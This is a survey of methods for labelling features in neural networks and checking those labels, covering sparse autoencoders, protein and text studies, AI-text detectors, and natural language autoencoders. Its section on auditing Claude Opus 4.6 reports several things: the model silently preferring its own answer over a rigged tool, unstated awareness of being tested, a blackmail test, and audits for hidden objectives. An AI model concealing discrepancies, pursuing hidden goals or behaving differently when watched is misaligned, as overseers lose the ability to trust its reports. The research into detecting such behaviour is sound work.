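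The researchers checked the labels by pasting images of real rulers and plasters into clean photographs and tinting others red. The model was highly sensitive to these changes, so the labels had pointed to a real weakness. But removing the 40 neurons (out of 512) with such labels reduced the sensitivity only slightly, so other parts of the model evidently contributed to it too. Retraining on images with added artefacts reduced it much more.

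One result doesn't fit the "red skin" label well. If the model treats red skin as evidence against melanoma, a red tint should make it more accurate on images of other lesions. Yet even after the neurons were removed, the tint lowered accuracy on those images by more than 20%. This doesn't show that the label was wrong, because the tint may have changed how the lesions themselves looked.

A similar audit of an ordinary image classifier suggested that it recognised oxen partly by palm trees, carts and Indian people. The model's "ox" score easily distinguished generated pictures showing only one of these from real pictures of oxen. When a generated picture showed all three, "ox" was among the model's top five guesses more than half the time. The labels were useful hypotheses here, and the test showed how much each one mattered.

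### Matching protein features to a database

Biology offers an unusually good external standard for checking labels, because experts have already marked the functional parts of many proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, a language model that reads a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The SAEs expanded the 320 neurons in each of the model's six layers into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated database, much as Network Dissection compares neurons with marked pixels.

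A feature often marks just a few positions in a long region (a domain), so Simon and Zou count precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

$$P = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the annotation}}{\text{all active amino acids}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{annotated domains with any activity}}{\text{all annotated domains}}$$

A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer met this threshold, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for neurons.

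When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs, hundreds of features tracked single amino acids, but none matched a biological concept. This test separated trained from randomized models much more clearly than the automatic label scores Heap and colleagues used on language models. Features that merely repeat the input can receive good labels, but they can't reproduce annotations that depend on a protein's structure or function.

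The criterion is still lenient. A feature that is active in every domain needs a precision of only one third to reach an F1 of 0.5, so two thirds of its activity could lie elsewhere. Three features matched the same family of barrel-shaped proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first was specific to that family, but the other two also responded to other barrel-shaped proteins, so the database's name was too narrow for them. Another feature was active on just two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long, so the domain's name indicates where the feature is active without describing what it responds to.

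Simon and Zou also tested a prediction about the model's output. Three features were active on the amino acid glycine when it recurred at every third position, as it does in collagen. Increasing their activation on a single glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Increasing the activation of general glycine features affected only the position where it was increased, which supported the distinction between the two kinds of feature.

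### Protein features with no known match

Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. To describe the rest, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write labels for a random sample of about 1,200 features, whether or not they matched a concept. Claude then used each label to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

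This is evidence that the labels help predict which proteins activate a feature. It is weaker evidence that they identify the pattern responsible, because Claude also saw the database's descriptions of the new proteins. A label that only names a protein family could do well if those descriptions mention the family. The sample also left out features with too few strongly activating proteins, which probably excluded many rare ones.

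Simon and Zou raise the possibility, still to be investigated, that some unmatched features correspond to patterns biologists have not yet catalogued. They have better evidence that some features reveal annotations missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One feature, which marks a conserved position in a known protein motif called the Nudix box, was strongly active on a protein that lacked this annotation in Swiss-Prot. A second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein. InterPro also confirmed a missing domain suggested by another feature. In both cases, it confirmed that the motif or domain was in the protein, but not its exact position. A third feature suggested binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but these sites still need validation.

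Apparent false alarms can therefore be correct, and the F1 scores may understate how good some matches are. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often a feature is right when it disagrees with the database.

### Labels as hypotheses about text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use labels to learn about a collection of texts, not about the model that reads them. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks:

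1. Train a small SAE on vectors that represent whole texts.
2. Use a regression to select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Have GPT-4o write three candidate labels for each selected feature, from texts on which it is strongly and weakly active, and keep the label that best separates the two groups.

A label can only inherit a feature's predictive power if it describes the feature well, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active, L be 1 when the label fits the text, and Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. If S(Z) is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature, and S(L) the same for the label, then

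$$S(L) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1-m}{\min\{P(Z=0),\,P(L=0)\}}$$

Here m is the share of active texts that fit the label or the share of fitting texts on which the feature is active, whichever is smaller. For a rare feature, the denominator is close to 1, so if m is 0.8, the label might lose about 0.2. That is large next to the biggest difference found for headlines (0.26). The guarantee is therefore weak for an imperfect label, and tests on new data are better evidence.

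For that test, the researchers generated 20 labels each for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts fitted each label, and the researchers used a regression to check whether the marks predicted the outcome. After correction for multiple tests, 45 of the 60 labels were significant predictors, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods.

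This 75% measures how often the hypotheses succeeded, not how accurately the labels described their features. The final test uses only the label and the outcome, so a label that misdescribes its feature will pass if it predicts clicks. For the speeches, when the researchers used the first label GPT-4o wrote for each feature without scoring candidates, 14 of 20 hypotheses were still significant, down from 15.

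More accurate labels do predict ratings better, though. For 20 features of restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues compared the best and worst of ten candidate labels. Together, the best labels explained 76% of the variation in ratings and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best label was about disputes over bills or refunds and predicted lower ratings, while the worst was about managers responding to a problem and had almost no predictive value.

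The researchers used Wikipedia to check the labels against human judgment. They defined the outcome as whether an article belonged to any of five categories chosen by Wikipedia's editors, then looked at whether the labels recovered those categories.

| Editors' category | Label | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Simpsons* episodes | episodes of *The Simpsons* | 0.92 |
| Roads in the northeastern US | a New York State Route | 0.71 |
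| Atlantic tropical cyclones | hurricanes or tropical storms | 0.52 |
| Other music articles | a rock band or musical act | 0.39 |
| Battles since 1800 | a historical battle | 0.36 |

All five labels are related to the right category, but only one fits it closely. GPT-4o rated the hurricane label as equivalent to its category, although articles often fit one but not the other. The scores don't show whether the label or the feature was too broad. Using only the strongest activations as examples could also make a label too narrow. On Wikipedia, it could produce a label about Napoleon for a feature that covered European leaders in general.

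A hypothesis can also pass the test and still lead readers to the wrong conclusion. In the speeches, which date from 2005 to 2007, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a strong sign of a Republican speaker. Republicans controlled Congress then, so the phrase probably reflects who was managing its business more than what the party believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can account for background factors they specify.

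In *Position*, a paper with many of the same authors, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. The results above support this when the hypotheses are tested afterwards, because a bad hypothesis then wastes little more than the effort of testing it.

### Rewriting and discarding labels

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, have people correct the labels, a step that most pipelines lack. They look for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each word in a large collection of text, they combine a vector describing its context with the probabilities the two models gave it, then train an SAE on the results. They keep features whose top examples show a clear difference between the models.

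Claude 3.5 Sonnet first checked whether a feature's examples, at most 50 words in context, formed a coherent group, and labelled them if they did. In a second round it received the label with the examples and could keep or replace the label, or reject the feature. Tjuatja and Neubig then rewrote slightly inaccurate labels by hand and discarded features whose labels they could not repair, for instance because fewer than ten examples fitted. This manual work should improve the final labels, but it also means their quality is not evidence of how well automatic labelling works.

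The researchers then tested eight labels on new text. Each label concerned a string, such as a tab or comma, that either Llama 2 13B or OLMo 2 13B had predicted better than the other model. If that difference carried over to writing, the model that predicted the string better should also produce it more often. In 500 texts from each model, six of the eight predictions were significant at the 5% level, but only three would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. One prediction failed because its string, "morrow" (as in "to-morrow"), appeared in none of the texts. In a larger sample of 5,000, it appeared 20 times for Llama and never for OLMo.

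### Explaining why a text was flagged

When a detector of AI-written text is used against a student or a job applicant, its labels serve as findings. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe detectors whose decisions people can inspect. They run a document through Gemma-2-2B, extract SAE features at four layers, and keep only features whose labels pass a threshold, usually a simulation score of 0.7. A weighted sum of these features gives the verdict, so the detector can list the labels of the features that contributed most.

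On one set of unfamiliar texts, the best version of the detector had an F1 score of 92%, compared with 75% for a version of Gemma fine-tuned in the usual way. Discarding features with low-scoring labels did not reduce the detector's F1 score. But a detector can be accurate even if its labels are not, so the team tested the labels separately. They gave Gemini one label at a time and asked it to rewrite a document without the property the label described. If the label is right, the rewrite should change the detector's output by about as much as the feature had contributed.

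The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for a more varied collection. Applying the threshold improved the correlation in all six comparisons, but in two of them it reduced the share of features for which the verdict moved in the expected direction. Gemini also wrote and scored the labels, so a person might apply the same words differently.

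In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A label that is too broad can still get a perfect score if the dataset lacks counterexamples. For instance, if a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", the label "Tom" will score perfectly on a dataset where "Tom" never appears anywhere else.

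One of the peer-review detector's most influential features has an overly broad label, "academic review feedback or peer review decisions", with a score of 0.87. Every document in the dataset is a peer review, yet the feature was active in 96,612 AI-written reviews and only 229 human ones. Another feature was active in more than 78,000 human reviews, so the dataset contains at least that many, and the label fits tens of thousands of documents in which this feature is inactive. The feature probably responds to some aspect of style or format that the label omits, so the label would not tell a reviewer accused of using AI why their review was flagged.

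Other labels are easier to verify. One feature was labeled as double colons after bold section headings, and an auditor can check that by looking for the colons. It was active in 11 human-written reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. Even with an accurate label, the feature may not be a fair reason to flag someone, and Dugan and colleagues leave it to the detector's operator to decide which features to allow. They also suspect that quirks of the dataset made AI-written reviews artificially easy to detect.

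## Do newer labelling methods give more accurate labels?

In the standard pipeline, an explainer with no special training reads a feature's top-activating examples and writes a label. Several projects from 2026 change the evidence the explainer uses, how it is trained, or both. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) and *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) both train a language model to write a label from the feature's direction. *SAEExplainer* rewards labels that lead to strong activations, while *SAEVerbalizer* only teaches its model to imitate existing labels. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), from Goodfire, AI agents ran experiments on neurons. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a whole activation vector instead of one feature.

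| Method | What it describes | What the explainer sees | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | One feature | Top-activating examples | No training for this task |
| SAEExplainer | One feature | The feature's direction | Imitating Neuronpedia labels, then labels that lead to strong activations |
| SAEVerbalizer | One feature | The feature's direction | Imitating filtered Neuronpedia labels |
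| Goodfire's agents | One neuron | Results of experiments | – |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation vector | The vector itself | Text from which a second model can rebuild the vector |

### Labels from a feature's direction

SAEExplainer's explainer never sees the passages that activate a feature. He and colleagues take the feature's direction v and add it to the explainer's own activation h at a placeholder token in the prompt, after scaling it to the same length as h:

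$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

The researchers first train the explainer on Neuronpedia's default labels. The explainer then proposes six labels for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each label, and the researchers record how strongly the texts activate the feature. Preference training then makes the explainer more likely to write labels like the best of the six and less likely to write labels like a clearly weaker one. They do this twice.

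The table shows averages over six layers from three models, with 300 features per layer, except for the human test. In the first test, a language model writes ten new texts from the label, and the score is the share that bring the feature to at least half its highest recorded activation. The input and output tests follow Gur-Arieh and colleagues. In the human test, three annotators each saw labels for 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated each feature, so guessing would score 50%.

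| Source of the label | New texts that activate the feature | Input test | Output test | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o mini) | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% | 74.7% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% | 81.3% |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 87.3% |

SAEExplainer has the best average on every test, but having Claude write the labels achieves about three quarters of the same gain over the default labels on the first and last tests. SAEExplainer's lead over Claude in the human test is three answers out of 50, which could be chance with only three annotators. He and colleagues tested statistical significance on one Llama layer, where SAEExplainer beat GPT-5 by 5.9 points on new texts (95% interval 2.2 to 9.7). They report no such test against Claude, whose labels scored closer to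 SAEExplainer's.

The first test also resembles the training reward, although the researchers used different prompts for the two. Both can favour labels that are too narrow. If a feature responds to all fruit, texts written from the label "bananas" will activate it every time. Oikarinen et al. found that such scores often don't drop when a label becomes too narrow. He et al. saw signs of this problem when they used ten candidate labels instead of two. More of the new texts activated the feature, but the output score fell. They describe a trade-off between maximum activation and broad meaning.

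One SAEExplainer example shows why strong activation isn't enough to establish that a label is accurate. SAEExplainer labelled a Llama feature as film titles containing "Hates", while GPT-5 had labelled it as third-person verbs ending in "-s". A text with three such invented titles activated the feature about four times as strongly as anything in Neuronpedia's records, and a text written from GPT-5's label did not activate it at all. SAEExplainer's label is clearly better, but the result doesn't show that the feature is limited to films. The human test is stronger evidence because its inactive texts were hard negatives, though its active texts all activated the feature strongly.

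SAEExplainer may also reduce the number of unrelated features with similar labels. He and colleagues took the 10% of feature pairs whose directions were furthest apart and measured what share had labels among the 10% most similar. The share was 15.9% for default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. It would be 10% if labels were unrelated to directions. SAEExplainer has an advantage on this test because it has access to the directions that define it. The test also leaves out close neighbours, which are harder to distinguish by label.

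Meng and colleagues' test cannot show whether their labels are more accurate than Neuronpedia's. A judge compares the two labels for each feature, and the score is the share of features whose labels agree. A new label that corrects a bad Neuronpedia label would therefore lower the score. The researchers kept only features whose Neuronpedia labels fitted the examples well, which makes agreement more meaningful but leaves out many of the features that most need a better label.

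The best model, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia on 52.3% of 1,000 features that passed the filter and 56.1% of another 1,000 that passed a stricter one. The same model without training reached 1–2%, so the direction contains information about the label. Agreement fell in later layers, to around 25% in the deepest one tested. In some selected disagreements, the new label seems better. For example, Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the feature always activated most strongly on the word "forever", which was the new label.

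The main attraction of this method is speed, because the trained model doesn't need to search a large body of text. It also labelled a second SAE at the same layer without further training, with 56–66% agreement. But the direction reflects what a feature writes, so a method that uses only the direction has no direct evidence of what activates the feature.

### Agents that experiment on neurons

Tigges and colleagues went back to labelling neurons, which most of the field had abandoned as too polysemantic. Neurons are part of the model itself, so using them avoids problems that come from training an SAE, such as absorption and features that disappear in a second run. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote descriptions, which a judge used to make predictions.

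Given a neuron's description, the judge could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This doesn't show how well the descriptions separate similar inputs, because random text is an easy comparison, as it is in detection tests. For example, the description "places in the United States" could do very well for a neuron that fires only on mentions of Colorado, since few random passages mention any American place.

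The judge's predictions of firing are also less reliable when the neuron rarely fires. If the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, and the neuron fires on one passage in 100, only 16% of the judge's predictions of firing are correct.

A second test measures whether a description captures the activity that affects the model's predictions. It switches a neuron off, which makes the predictions worse, then puts back activations that the judge simulated from the description and measures how much of the damage is reversed. The simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. This test is more informative than an ordinary simulation score because it weights mistakes by their effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations.

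The focus on strong activations has some justification. When the team removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks, its loss rose by only 2.9%. That is an average, though, so the damage could still be serious on rare kinds of text. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. Like SAEExplainer's reward, this confirms that the description names something that activates the neuron, but not that it covers everything that does. Running experiments doesn't guarantee better scores, since Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent scored slightly below the standard pipeline.

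### Do neurons have only a few roles?

A short description can be accurate only if the neuron does few distinct things. Tigges and colleagues count these by role instead of topic. They trace which earlier neurons caused each firing and how it affected later ones, then group firings with similar connections into "modes". They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. Firings on texts about different topics can belong to the same mode, so a neuron can have far fewer modes than there are topics in its top-activating examples.

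In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives rough figures for another model, Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

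These figures depend heavily on what counts as one role. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He regards this as one role that expanded to related text. Someone who read only the top-activating examples might count two or three meanings, and a label for any one of them would miss the others. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and presents them as a working hypothesis.

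*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some independent support. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John", so the label misses the neuron's role even though that role is simple.

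In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether such neurons are useful in safety work. They chose neurons by combining activating passages, automatic descriptions and evidence about outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is more encouraging than the 2023 test in which Huang and colleagues found that neurons chosen by their labels mostly had no more effect than random ones. But the newer result doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed to the choice of neurons.

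### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text z and tries to rebuild the vector. If R(z) is the rebuilt vector, training reduces the average error

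$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The verbalizer now trains first on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from this style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so there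 is little sign that they contain a hidden code.

The researchers tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could anticipate what information an activation should contain. Results improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved, but the tests didn't compare NLA descriptions with SAE labels.

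The descriptions also contain many false details, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. For instance, when the NLA described an activation from a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more often right than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes. These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the original, so they don't measure how often the NLA is wrong about the model's reasoning.

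The verbalizer is also impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. An SAE label can be reused every time its feature is active.

### How auditors checked the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the most obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. These examples are strong corroboration because they existed independently of the NLA's descriptions.

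In another case, the researchers gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that over the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions also referred to deception when Opus answered. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, but the graph doesn't test either reading.

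A model's unstated awareness of being tested is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if the description of at least one token referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Opus's responses never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

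Because one positive description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure flagged 4% of a control set of real coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. In a test where Opus could resort to blackmail, the measure also showed less awareness of testing than Opus expressed openly. The researchers therefore use it only to compare conditions. It rose and fell as expected when they steered Opus towards or away from awareness of testing, and it never rose when they made the prompts more realistic.

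NLAs also helped in the auditing game of Marks and colleagues, where auditors try to find a model's hidden objective. AI auditors with an NLA found the objective in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data that created it. According to Anthropic, auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on the same kind of general text did not reliably help.

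This is a real advantage, although the auditors still failed in most attempts. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the objective as well as on the activation. This makes little difference to an auditor who wants to uncover the objective, but it means the text may not accurately describe the activation. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

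### Can a description identify an activation without explaining it?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. In their example, one part of a description names apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the other claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right vector, in which case the second could be false or missing without lowering the reconstruction score.

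Šekrst and Geld find support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that text helps reconstruction by being close to the right subject, whether or not it is true. The trends were noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

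The best reply comes from experiments in which researchers steered the model by editing a description. They rebuilt one vector from the original text and another from the edited text, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation. In one test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, steering with the difference made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice.

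Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice but question whether it was a belief about rewards, because the steering vector may have worked like a new instruction. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The objection is strongest for awareness of testing, because a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also be more active in evaluations and less active with realistic prompts. The steering result is somewhat harder to explain this way, because the researchers built the steering vector from a prompt in which they stated that the model was being tested. But they added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the result may partly show that the NLA can read what they added.

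Ordinary labels have a similar weakness, since a label can predict when a feature is active by naming something that usually accompanies the real cause. The objection limits what reconstruction can prove, but it doesn't show that most NLA descriptions are wrong. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims about what activates a state separately from claims about what the state does, and marking the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention tests them. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If the vector does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

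### An experiment in which both kinds of evidence failed

An NLA can also help label individual features. A small experiment in May 2026 tested this on 40 features from layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one set of labels from each feature's five strongest examples, and another from an NLA's descriptions of Gemma's activations at the point in each example where the feature was most active. A newer Claude model then judged both sets on the next ten examples and on random passages that activated other features. Both sets scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

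The researcher suggested that the five strongest examples had too little in common with the next ten. One feature fits this explanation. Its top three examples were about selling on the website Redbubble, but the fourth came from a honey shop, the seventh was a note about a software fix, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. No short label would cover all of these, so the problem is probably the feature rather than the label. But this can't easily explain the overall result, because other teams' labels have scored well above chance on wider ranges of activation. The researcher acknowledged that the scoring may have been faulty. Running the same test on a few features with obvious meanings would help to show whether it was.

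The researcher then proposed choosing the evidence to suit the feature, by sorting features into four types:

- **Input features** have similar text at and just before the peak of each activation.
- **Output features** have similar text just after the peak.
- **Cross features** show a pattern only when the text before and after the peak is read together.
- **Obscure features** show no clear pattern in any of these places.

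To sort them automatically, a program would cut the same window of text from each of a feature's k strongest examples and turn each window into a vector e. The score for that window is the average similarity between all pairs:

$$C = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Under this proposal, which is still untested, a method that needs little compute would label input and output features, a stronger model would label cross features, and a person would label obscure features, with help from an NLA where one exists. Choosing the evidence before writing a label makes sense, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on inputs and labels based on outputs usually did best on different tests. But the text after an activation peak shows what usually comes next in the dataset, which may differ from what the feature promotes. Some features that Liu and Deng studied change where the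 model directs its attention without promoting recognisable words. The proposal could class such a feature as obscure even if its role is clear.
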